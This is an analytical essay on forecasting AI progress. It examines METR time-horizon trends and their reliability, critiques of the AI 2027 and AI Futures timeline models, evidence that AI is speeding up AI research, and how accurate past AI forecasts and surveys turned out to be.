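An employer would rarely accept work that fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, though both doubled at about the same rate. If we assume a factor of five, Opus 4.6 starts at 2.4 hours instead of 12, and the dates for reaching a working month become August 2027, April 2028 and July 2029. The gap is wider for some models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, a factor of almost eleven.

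In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simple explanation for the gap, which is that an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grows by a fixed length, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. The observed gap is a factor of four to six, so reliability is even harder to achieve than this model implies.

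If a model's 50% horizon is 12 hours, five times its 80% horizon, METR's curve implies a horizon of 56 minutes at 90% reliability and about three and a half minutes at 99%. The 99% figure is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it would take many more short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the estimate. "AI can do 12-hour tasks" is a poor summary of this curve, because the horizon falls so steeply as the required reliability rises.

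The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview scored "at least 16 hours", with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours. Every value in the table beyond the starting value is therefore outside the range METR can check.

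Even within that range, length is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same difficulty. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again, or rises steeply, between a day and a year.

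Software tasks also leave out most of what people do at work. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the result, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's contractors start without knowing the project. When METR tried its method on repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI's success matched the contractors' times. At that ratio, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and 2 hours 24 minutes of an experienced maintainer's work.

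The evidence on how much this matters for the trend is mixed. AI did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length but improved on them about as fast, and METR found similar exponential growth in other fields from different starting points. That suggests AI will master such work later rather than never, at least where a computer can grade it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) criticized people for treating METR's results as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when the results were little evidence about AGI. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends METR's trends to tasks that take a working year, describes its dates as extrapolations, not forecasts of when AI will replace software products.

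A horizon can vary greatly with the reliability required and the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecast 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Its estimate for 90% reliability on the same tasks was only hours or days.

### Three curves through the same points

A constant doubling time is an assumption. Growth could speed up, for example if AI starts doing AI research, or level off as companies run out of money, chips or easy improvements. The three invented curves below all pass through 12 hours in February 2026, when each is doubling about every four months.

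| Curve | February 2025 | February 2026 | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: every doubling takes 4 months | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| Faster than exponential: each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 2.1 hours | 12 hours | March 2027 | November 2027 |
| Levelling off at 200 hours | 1.4 hours | 12 hours | January 2028 | Never |

A year before they meet, the curves differ by about 45 minutes. METR's confidence interval for a single model can be far wider. Data from many models help narrow the choice between curves, but correlated errors limit how much they help. If METR happened to pick easy tasks, every model looks better. By 2028, one curve has passed a working year, one is half a year from it, and one never reaches it.

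METR defends the exponential as the best description so far. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects a levelling-off curve, because it has seen no slowdown and because the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data would give very different ceilings. This is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling from the data, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

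Companies recently began to spend much more on *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward success. *METR time horizons now 10x year* argues that this spending produced a burst of progress that will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes a sizable share of the computing budget and spending on it can no longer grow faster than the whole budget. Kwa and colleagues also expect limits on computing to slow the trend, but they expect more training in acting independently, or AI that automates research, to speed it up.

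### The critique of the AI 2027 model

The best-known forecast built on METR's trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025. In one version of the timelines model behind it, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last, as in the table above. If the first doubling takes *D* months, all the doublings together take

*D* × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10*D*

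The infinitely many doublings take a finite total time. If the first doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it started at 12 hours or 12 seconds.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model, arguing that its authors had given little evidence for this curve, that the curve matched past data badly, and that it made the result surprisingly insensitive to how capable AI was at the start. Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected some errors, but still thought growth would probably become faster than exponential.

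The best argument for Lifland's view is that people can keep working on a project for as long as it takes. An AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks, so its horizon would be infinite, a possibility Kwa and colleagues also mention. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if AGI ever arrives, the horizon has to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

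But that argument doesn't settle when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. A curve that bends in 2040 fits the argument as well as one that bent in 2025. On this point titotal's objection stands. Lifland himself later wrote that his median for a superhuman coder had been 2030 when the model gave December 2028, because he expected the model to contain mistakes nobody had found. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other authors did.

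### How the AI Futures model works

The AI Futures Project replaced this model at the end of 2025. The new one tracks *effective compute*, which accounts for both computing power and improvements in algorithms. If a company doubles its computing power, and its algorithms improve so that they need half as much for the same result, its effective compute grows fourfold.

The model projects how fast computing power and the number of researchers will grow, and uses these projections to estimate how fast effective compute will grow. It also requires an estimate of how much effective compute it would take to produce an automated coder, an AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers. The original method was to choose the time horizon such a coder would need and calculate how much effective compute would produce it. As effective compute grows in the simulation, AI takes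 over more of the coding, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. Running the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs produces a distribution over dates.

The first results put the automated coder later than many readers of *AI 2027* expected. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. It quoted Kokotajlo as saying that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, but that his forecast had been later than 2027 even when he published the scenario. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained of substantial errors in such reports. The model gives different answers because each author enters different inputs. Its website switched from showing Lifland's to showing Kokotajlo's to reduce confusion.

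In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to METR's new tasks and added three recent AI systems, and Lifland's median date for the automated coder moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he also shortened the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowered the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

The simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how much each change mattered. From an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours, the old requirement of three working years is 11.3 doublings away, and the new requirement of one year is 9.7. The automated coder arrives in spring 2031 with the old doubling time and requirement, and in spring 2029 with the new ones. Lowering the requirement, a judgment based on how impressive one model seemed, accounts for six to nine months of the difference, depending on which change we make first. The faster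 doubling time accounts for the other 15 to 17 months.

Both dates are later than Kokotajlo's actual medians, the first by about a year and a half and the second by most of a year, probably because his model lets doublings get shorter as AI improves. The assumption that titotal criticized therefore still has a large effect, although the new model derives part of the speed-up from the automation of research instead of assuming it.

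By August, Lifland and colleagues were calling the weaknesses of the time-horizon method "huge", because it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an automated coder and people disagreed strongly about how far the curve would bend. They added two other ways of setting the requirement. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, uses *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's programmers.

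An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the forecast extrapolates uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimated that current uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His guess of 2 lies between a METR study's finding of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate, and the average of 4 that Anthropic staff reported in a survey. Starting from 1.04 instead gives spring 2030, and starting from 4 gives September 2027.

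The estimate of how fast uplift is growing is even less certain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but the AI Futures Project notes that the earlier figure was the median for 30 of the heaviest users and the later one was a geometric mean. It lengthened its estimate of the doubling time to correct for one unusually strong model, then lengthened it again because other researchers thought progress was slower.

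All three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo hadn't calculated the results in advance, and he took the agreement as a reason for slightly more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, already knowing roughly when they expected the automated coder to arrive, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. The agreement would be stronger evidence if people with different expectations had chosen the inputs separately.

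The published forecasts also include adjustments based on the forecasters' judgment. Brendan Halstead's inputs gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowered it to 60% because 70% seemed overconfident. In an earlier explanation from the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that the main remaining difference between his view and Kokotajlo's was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding agents was leading. When a reader pointed out in August that their forecasts hadn't moved closer together, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

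### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

If AI makes AI research faster, better AI arrives sooner and speeds up research again. The strength of this loop depends on what limits research. Researchers need ideas, code, and computing power for experiments, so writing twice as much code won't double progress if they still have to wait for scarce chips.

Until recently, few forecasters expected a large effect soon. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration in effective compute was before 2029. The median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When told to assume that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed. Evidently, much of the superforecasters'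 doubt was about whether AI would become that capable.

METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is the best evidence so far that the loop has started. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup.

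People working with AI's help still did most of the research. In informal polls, staff with the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. We would expect the gap between 12 and 1.9 if staff exaggerated, or if faster programmers soon have to wait for something else.

METR's figure may be too high for two reasons, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may be improving fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to another year of progress, but it wasn't confident, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was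 helping, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Outsiders are unlikely to see such a bend in the trend. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

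Time horizons can't confirm it either. If their growth had sped up by the same factor of 1.9, the doubling time would have fallen from 89 days to 47, and a simple extrapolation from 12 hours would put a horizon of one working month in August 2026 and one working year in January 2027. METR's tasks are too short to show whether AI reached the one-month horizon. If it did, that would mainly show that a month-long horizon on tidy software tasks means little, because Anthropic still needed its researchers in October.

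Lifland and colleagues calculate from the report that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three. Lifland and colleagues then kept only the simulation runs that matched this acceleration, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. When they also required the runs to match an estimate for May, the model's date moved later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

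Discarding runs that disagree with new evidence is reasonable if the model is basically right and only its inputs were uncertain. But a result that had less than a 4% chance under the model is also a reason to suspect the model, and the remaining runs may match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. The authors looked for what had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion. Their simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model, so they add to the case for an early date made by the February figure. But several of them start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about itself, so if the true acceleration is 1.3, near the bottom of METR's range, most of these dates are too early.

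## How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will outperform humans at everything, but the target dates have passed for many narrower AI forecasts about particular tasks, test scores and company revenues.

### Scoring a probability

Forecasting tournaments use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If an event happens, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and someone who gave it 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16.

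One such result proves little about which forecaster is better. If the event happens after the first forecaster gave it a 10% chance and the second gave it 40%, that is some evidence for the second, by 4 to 1. But if they give the same two forecasts for three more events and none of them happens, each of those results favours the first forecaster by 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5 to 1. Together the three favour her by about 3.4 to 1, which almost cancels the evidence from the first event.

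*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists *resolution* alongside calibration as a component of a good score. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help people decide when to carry an umbrella, and her average score is 0.21. Another forecaster says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest, and it rains exactly as often as she says. She is equally well calibrated but has a better average score, 0.09.

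### Early promises

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They could not by 1985. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously be better at reading scans within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals are still training radiologists in 2026.

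People remember these predictions because they failed, so they don't show how accurate such predictions usually were. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a more systematic collection of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, most often 15 to 25 years ahead. They also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no support for it. That pattern would mean older people gave nearer dates, but AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, an edited version of the same collection, shows almost no correlation between age and the number of years predicted.

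*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that a spreadsheet error lies behind the best-known conclusion from this work, that experts' predicted dates looked no different from anyone else's. Sarma and colleagues still cite that conclusion. The spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how people justified their predictions, in which 62 of the 95 entries relied on "expert authority". This could class an expert who argued from a model as a non-expert and a journalist who quoted experts as an expert, and it put the futurist Ray Kurzweil in both groups.

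Both men agreed that they had made a mistake, and Armstrong compared the actual groups.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups seem to differ. The table doesn't show which group is more accurate, and AGI researchers may have chosen their field because they expected success soon.

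Armstrong and Sotala also found that predictions which had already failed looked much like the whole set, and inferred that newer predictions were probably no better. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* objects that predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people predict AI in ten, twenty and thirty years respectively. By the end of 2010, six of the twelve predictions have failed: three of the ten-year ones, two of the twenty-year ones and one of the thirty-year ones. The failed predictions average 17 years and the whole set averages 20, even though people made the same predictions each time. So if failed predictions look like the whole set, later predictions must differ from earlier ones.

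AI Impacts compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found them very similar. The six from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But those six were public statements, which tend to give earlier dates than surveys do. The median answer in Michie's 1972 survey was 50 years, so Simon's colleagues may well have been less optimistic than he was.

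Forecasts that always put AI twenty years away are often mocked, but they aren't necessarily irrational. Someone who sees a steady 5% chance of AI arriving each year will always have a median date about fourteen years ahead. After decades in which it hasn't arrived, though, they need a reason not to lower the 5%.

### Two surveys of the same tasks

In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the answers in about 2023. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. Their date for the history essay, 2023, was exactly right. Only one result fell outside their 90% range. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds* by then, but it had not.

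AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022, mostly with new respondents. Nine milestones came earlier than this second group's median forecasts, and none came later. Respondents expected AI to become capable of winning the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey and reached five milestones that respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

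The count of nine early milestones and none late exaggerates the bias, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could yet be late in 2023. The size of the errors is better evidence. Eight of the 32 milestones arrived before the date by which respondents gave them a 10% chance of happening. If the respondents' probabilities had been well calibrated, we would expect about three to arrive that early.

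Alexander suspects that researchers were choosing a number of years that sounded about right, whatever the current year. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved by three years. It would have stayed the same if researchers had kept to a fixed date, and moved by six years if they had always given the same number of years. If Alexander is right, the 2016 respondents looked prescient partly because AI happened to arrive on their schedule, and the 2022 respondents made the same kind of guess six years too late. The expected order of the milestones was also barely related to the actual order.

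Forecasting platforms also had trouble. According to Alexander, Metaculus's forecast for the easier of its two questions on general AI moved from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared, then moved much of the way back, and became earlier again in spring 2022. If the most recent of these forecasts was right, the one from three years earlier was 25 years off.

Some of Metaculus's shorter-term forecasts were better. Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of them in 2019, and 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of research papers, so there was no overall bias. About 70% of the forecasts beat an even spread of probability over the possible answers. Some of the questions had little to do with AI, which weakens the test. For example, the question about the world's top 500 supercomputers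 mostly concerned machines that run scientific simulations.

### The 2022 tournament

Later in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a four-month competition with 169 superforecasters and experts. Hadshar describes the format in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*. Participants made their own forecasts, then revised them over several stages while debating in teams. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For questions that nobody can score for decades, they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

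By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI results that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
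|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models made all four events more likely, so the events weren't independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1-in-32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, if a single advance determined all four outcomes, the chance of all four would be that of the least likely event, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The results therefore favour the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor of somewhere between 4 and 65, though the experts also underestimated AI progress.

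Forecasters also overestimate some technologies. In the same tournament, both groups were far too optimistic about clean energy. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that experts are too cautious about technology would have made them worse.

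Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the average participant did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing changes and the other that the current trend continues. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule. This modestly supports forecasters who start from trends, at least over two or three years.

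People can also learn from a wrong forecast. In 2021, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks, and progress on MATH was much faster than they expected. He then made his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, he reports that he and the Metaculus crowd were both well calibrated, with the crowd slightly ahead, and that the tournament's AI experts came next. He graded his own forecasts, but against published scores that anyone could check.

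### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The most accurate forecasters of recent AI test scores are probably the 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes most of them as early in their careers and worried about catastrophe, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. On a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, they forecast a score of 1.1, and the best AI reached 1.13. They underestimated AI on a cybersecurity test, forecasting 62% when the result was 82%.

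The forecasters' biggest error was about revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion may have misled some of them. But Epoch AI calculates that even if revenue had tripled in a year from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, which was at the high end of the growth respondents assumed, it would have reached only $19.2 billion.

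LEAP's panelists predicted AI test scores less accurately than Epoch AI's respondents, even though they made their forecasts later. In August 2025 Todd, a panelist, forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. So most panelists expected a lower score by the end of 2026 than Epoch AI's respondents had correctly expected by the end of 2025. By September 2026 the best score on FrontierMath was 94%.

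AI progress also quickly outpaced LEAP's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of the hardest problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed.

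The test behind this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the article. GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved one each, though between them they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, a model that scores 33% might solve anywhere from about 15% to 58% of similar ones. Todd's review gives AI a score of 53% by the end of 2025, compared with the institute's 33%. The problems change over time, so he may have used a different set. Both figures are well above the forecast for 2026.

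Forecasting a test score also requires judging how good the test is. Epoch AI's respondents expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, but the result was 80.9%. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the gap. But according to The Decoder, OpenAI released an audit in February 2026 of 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500 problems, enough to make scores above 84% hard to reach honestly. The forecasters may have judged the models' ability correctly and missed because of the faulty tests.

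### Checking Todd's scorecard

Several of Todd's examples match the forecasters' own data, and the 2022 tournament supports his claim that superforecasters were slower than experts to expect progress. He also reports mistakes of his own. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that the faster pace since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, although on a steady exponential trend it is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

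Todd's claim that almost everyone underestimated recent progress is too strong, because Epoch AI's respondents were close on most tests and too optimistic about one. He also scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when AI could already have beaten a forecast but couldn't yet have fallen short of one. For example, he reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by December, and that the companies had passed $100 billion by July. His own forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI companies may prove too high, but he couldn't yet count it as a miss. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so fast progress supports his earlier case.

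His most striking example is from mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians haven't formally validated the proof, and that could take several years. OpenAI has since claimed solutions to hundreds of other open problems.

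If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, the median date was 28 years too late. A researcher who gave 2054 as her 50% date might still have allowed a 10% chance of success by 2027, so her full forecast could have been less wrong than her median suggests. Todd gave a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027, which would score 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". One success like this doesn't make Schmidt a reliable forecaster, since someone who makes many bold predictions will sometimes be right.

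*AI 2027* has also done well so far. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, but the estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario. If that pace continued, an event set two years after the scenario's April 2025 publication would happen between mid-2027 and early 2028. Revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario said the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

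The early part of the scenario was the easiest to get right because it mostly continued existing trends. The more disputed part, in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up enormously, has barely been tested. The scenario also describes only one path in detail, and Todd notes that its authors chose the path they thought most likely rather than their median. It described 2025 and 2026 well, but that doesn't by itself make its later chapters reliable.

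### Errors in both directions

Some AI company leaders gave dates that were too early. In 2024 Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, but that hadn't happened across the industry by September. Todd suggests that readers should have taken a leader's forecast of six months to mean six to eighteen.

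The same correction may not apply to Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years, because a three-year forecast could fail for reasons that never affect a six-month one, such as the need for a new idea. If delays do grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, his range becomes two to nine years, or 2028 to 2035.

Predictions of quick effects on work have mostly failed. Armstrong and Sotala cite a 2011 prediction that AI would be replacing scientists and people in other thinking professions within a decade. Todd and most of LEAP's panelists expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none, though the panels underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would improve.

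AI may be affecting narrower groups. At the 15 largest technology companies, people with up to a year's experience made up 7% of new hires when LEAP asked about them in late 2025, down from 15% in both 2019 and 2023. Some panelists attributed the drop to AI and others to the wider economy.

The table sets some of these misses side by side.

| Forecast | Predicted | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
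| Superforecasters, 2022: Olympiad gold by mid-2025 | 2.3% chance | It happened | Too slow |
| Experts, 2022: carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes | Too fast |
| Epoch AI's respondents: revenue of three AI companies in 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Epoch AI's respondents: Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
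| LEAP experts: hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any single human | By the end of 2025 | Not by then | Too fast |

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect AGI soon predict, but useful only as fast as people who expect it later predict. The results mostly fit this view, but revenue is an important exception. Customers pay for AI because they find it useful, or expect to, and their spending grew faster than even optimistic forecasters predicted. Perhaps AI helps individual workers long before it changes a country's total output.

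Forecasters have also been too sure of themselves. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, asked readers of his website for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer to each of 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was how AI would rank against human competitors in a programming contest. The ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no single answer could fall within more than half of them.

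Carlini could therefore detect overconfidence before anyone knew the results. Everyone in a calibrated group can be wrong about one question, but over many questions about 90% of their ranges should contain the answer, and he reports the same pattern across the questions. Readers who expected AGI soon and readers who thought language models were useless both gave ranges that were too narrow. The readers were volunteers who may have answered quickly, so professionals might do better.

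### Does short-range accuracy identify who is right about AGI?

So far there is little sign that people who predict next year's test scores well also tend to give early dates for AGI. If they did, we would have some reason to believe the early dates. Among Epoch AI's respondents, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100.

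One explanation is that people who disagree about when AGI will arrive often make similar predictions for the next year. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, with Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ mainly over how much progress towards AGI a high test score indicates. If both expect AI to score 80% on a test next year and it does, the result gives no reason to favour either man's AGI forecast.

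A test is useful only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose people who expect AI to outperform humans sooner give some result a 60% chance, and people who expect it later give it 40%. If it happens, the odds shift towards the earlier dates by a factor of 1.5. Five independent results like this, all in the same direction, would shift the odds by a factor of 7.6. In practice the results are rarely independent, since one good model can produce all five. The two sides would probably disagree more about whether AI can finish a month's project unsupervised than about how it will do on another exam.

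A forecaster's reasons matter more than her average score. If she chose a late date for AGI because she assumed slow progress on mathematics, she should now move it earlier, because that assumption was wrong. She has much less reason to move it if she expected the test scores but thinks that jobs require abilities the tests don't measure.

The reasoning behind long-range forecasts is sometimes confused. Hadshar reports that after the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of the forecasters contradicted themselves.

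Sarma and colleagues recommend regular tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, with a record of how well each kind of forecaster does. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to extend such records to distant questions. Some of the 2022 tournament's medium-range forecasts will come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%, although only five experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%), which will barely help to show which group forecasts better.

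## The difference between a likely future and a preferred one

Critics often dismiss early forecasts for AGI as wishful thinking, while enthusiasts dismiss late ones as denial. To judge these accusations, we need to distinguish a likely future from a preferred one and know how much people's wishes affect their forecasts.

### Possible, probable and preferable

Futures studies, the academic study of how the future might turn out, has distinguished likely futures from preferred ones for decades. Roy Amara, writing in 1974 and 1981, was one of several futurists who divided futures into possible, probable and preferable ones. *The Futures Cone, use and history* (Voros, 2017) describes a diagram based on such divisions, a cone that starts at the present and widens with time because more outcomes are possible in fifty years than next week.

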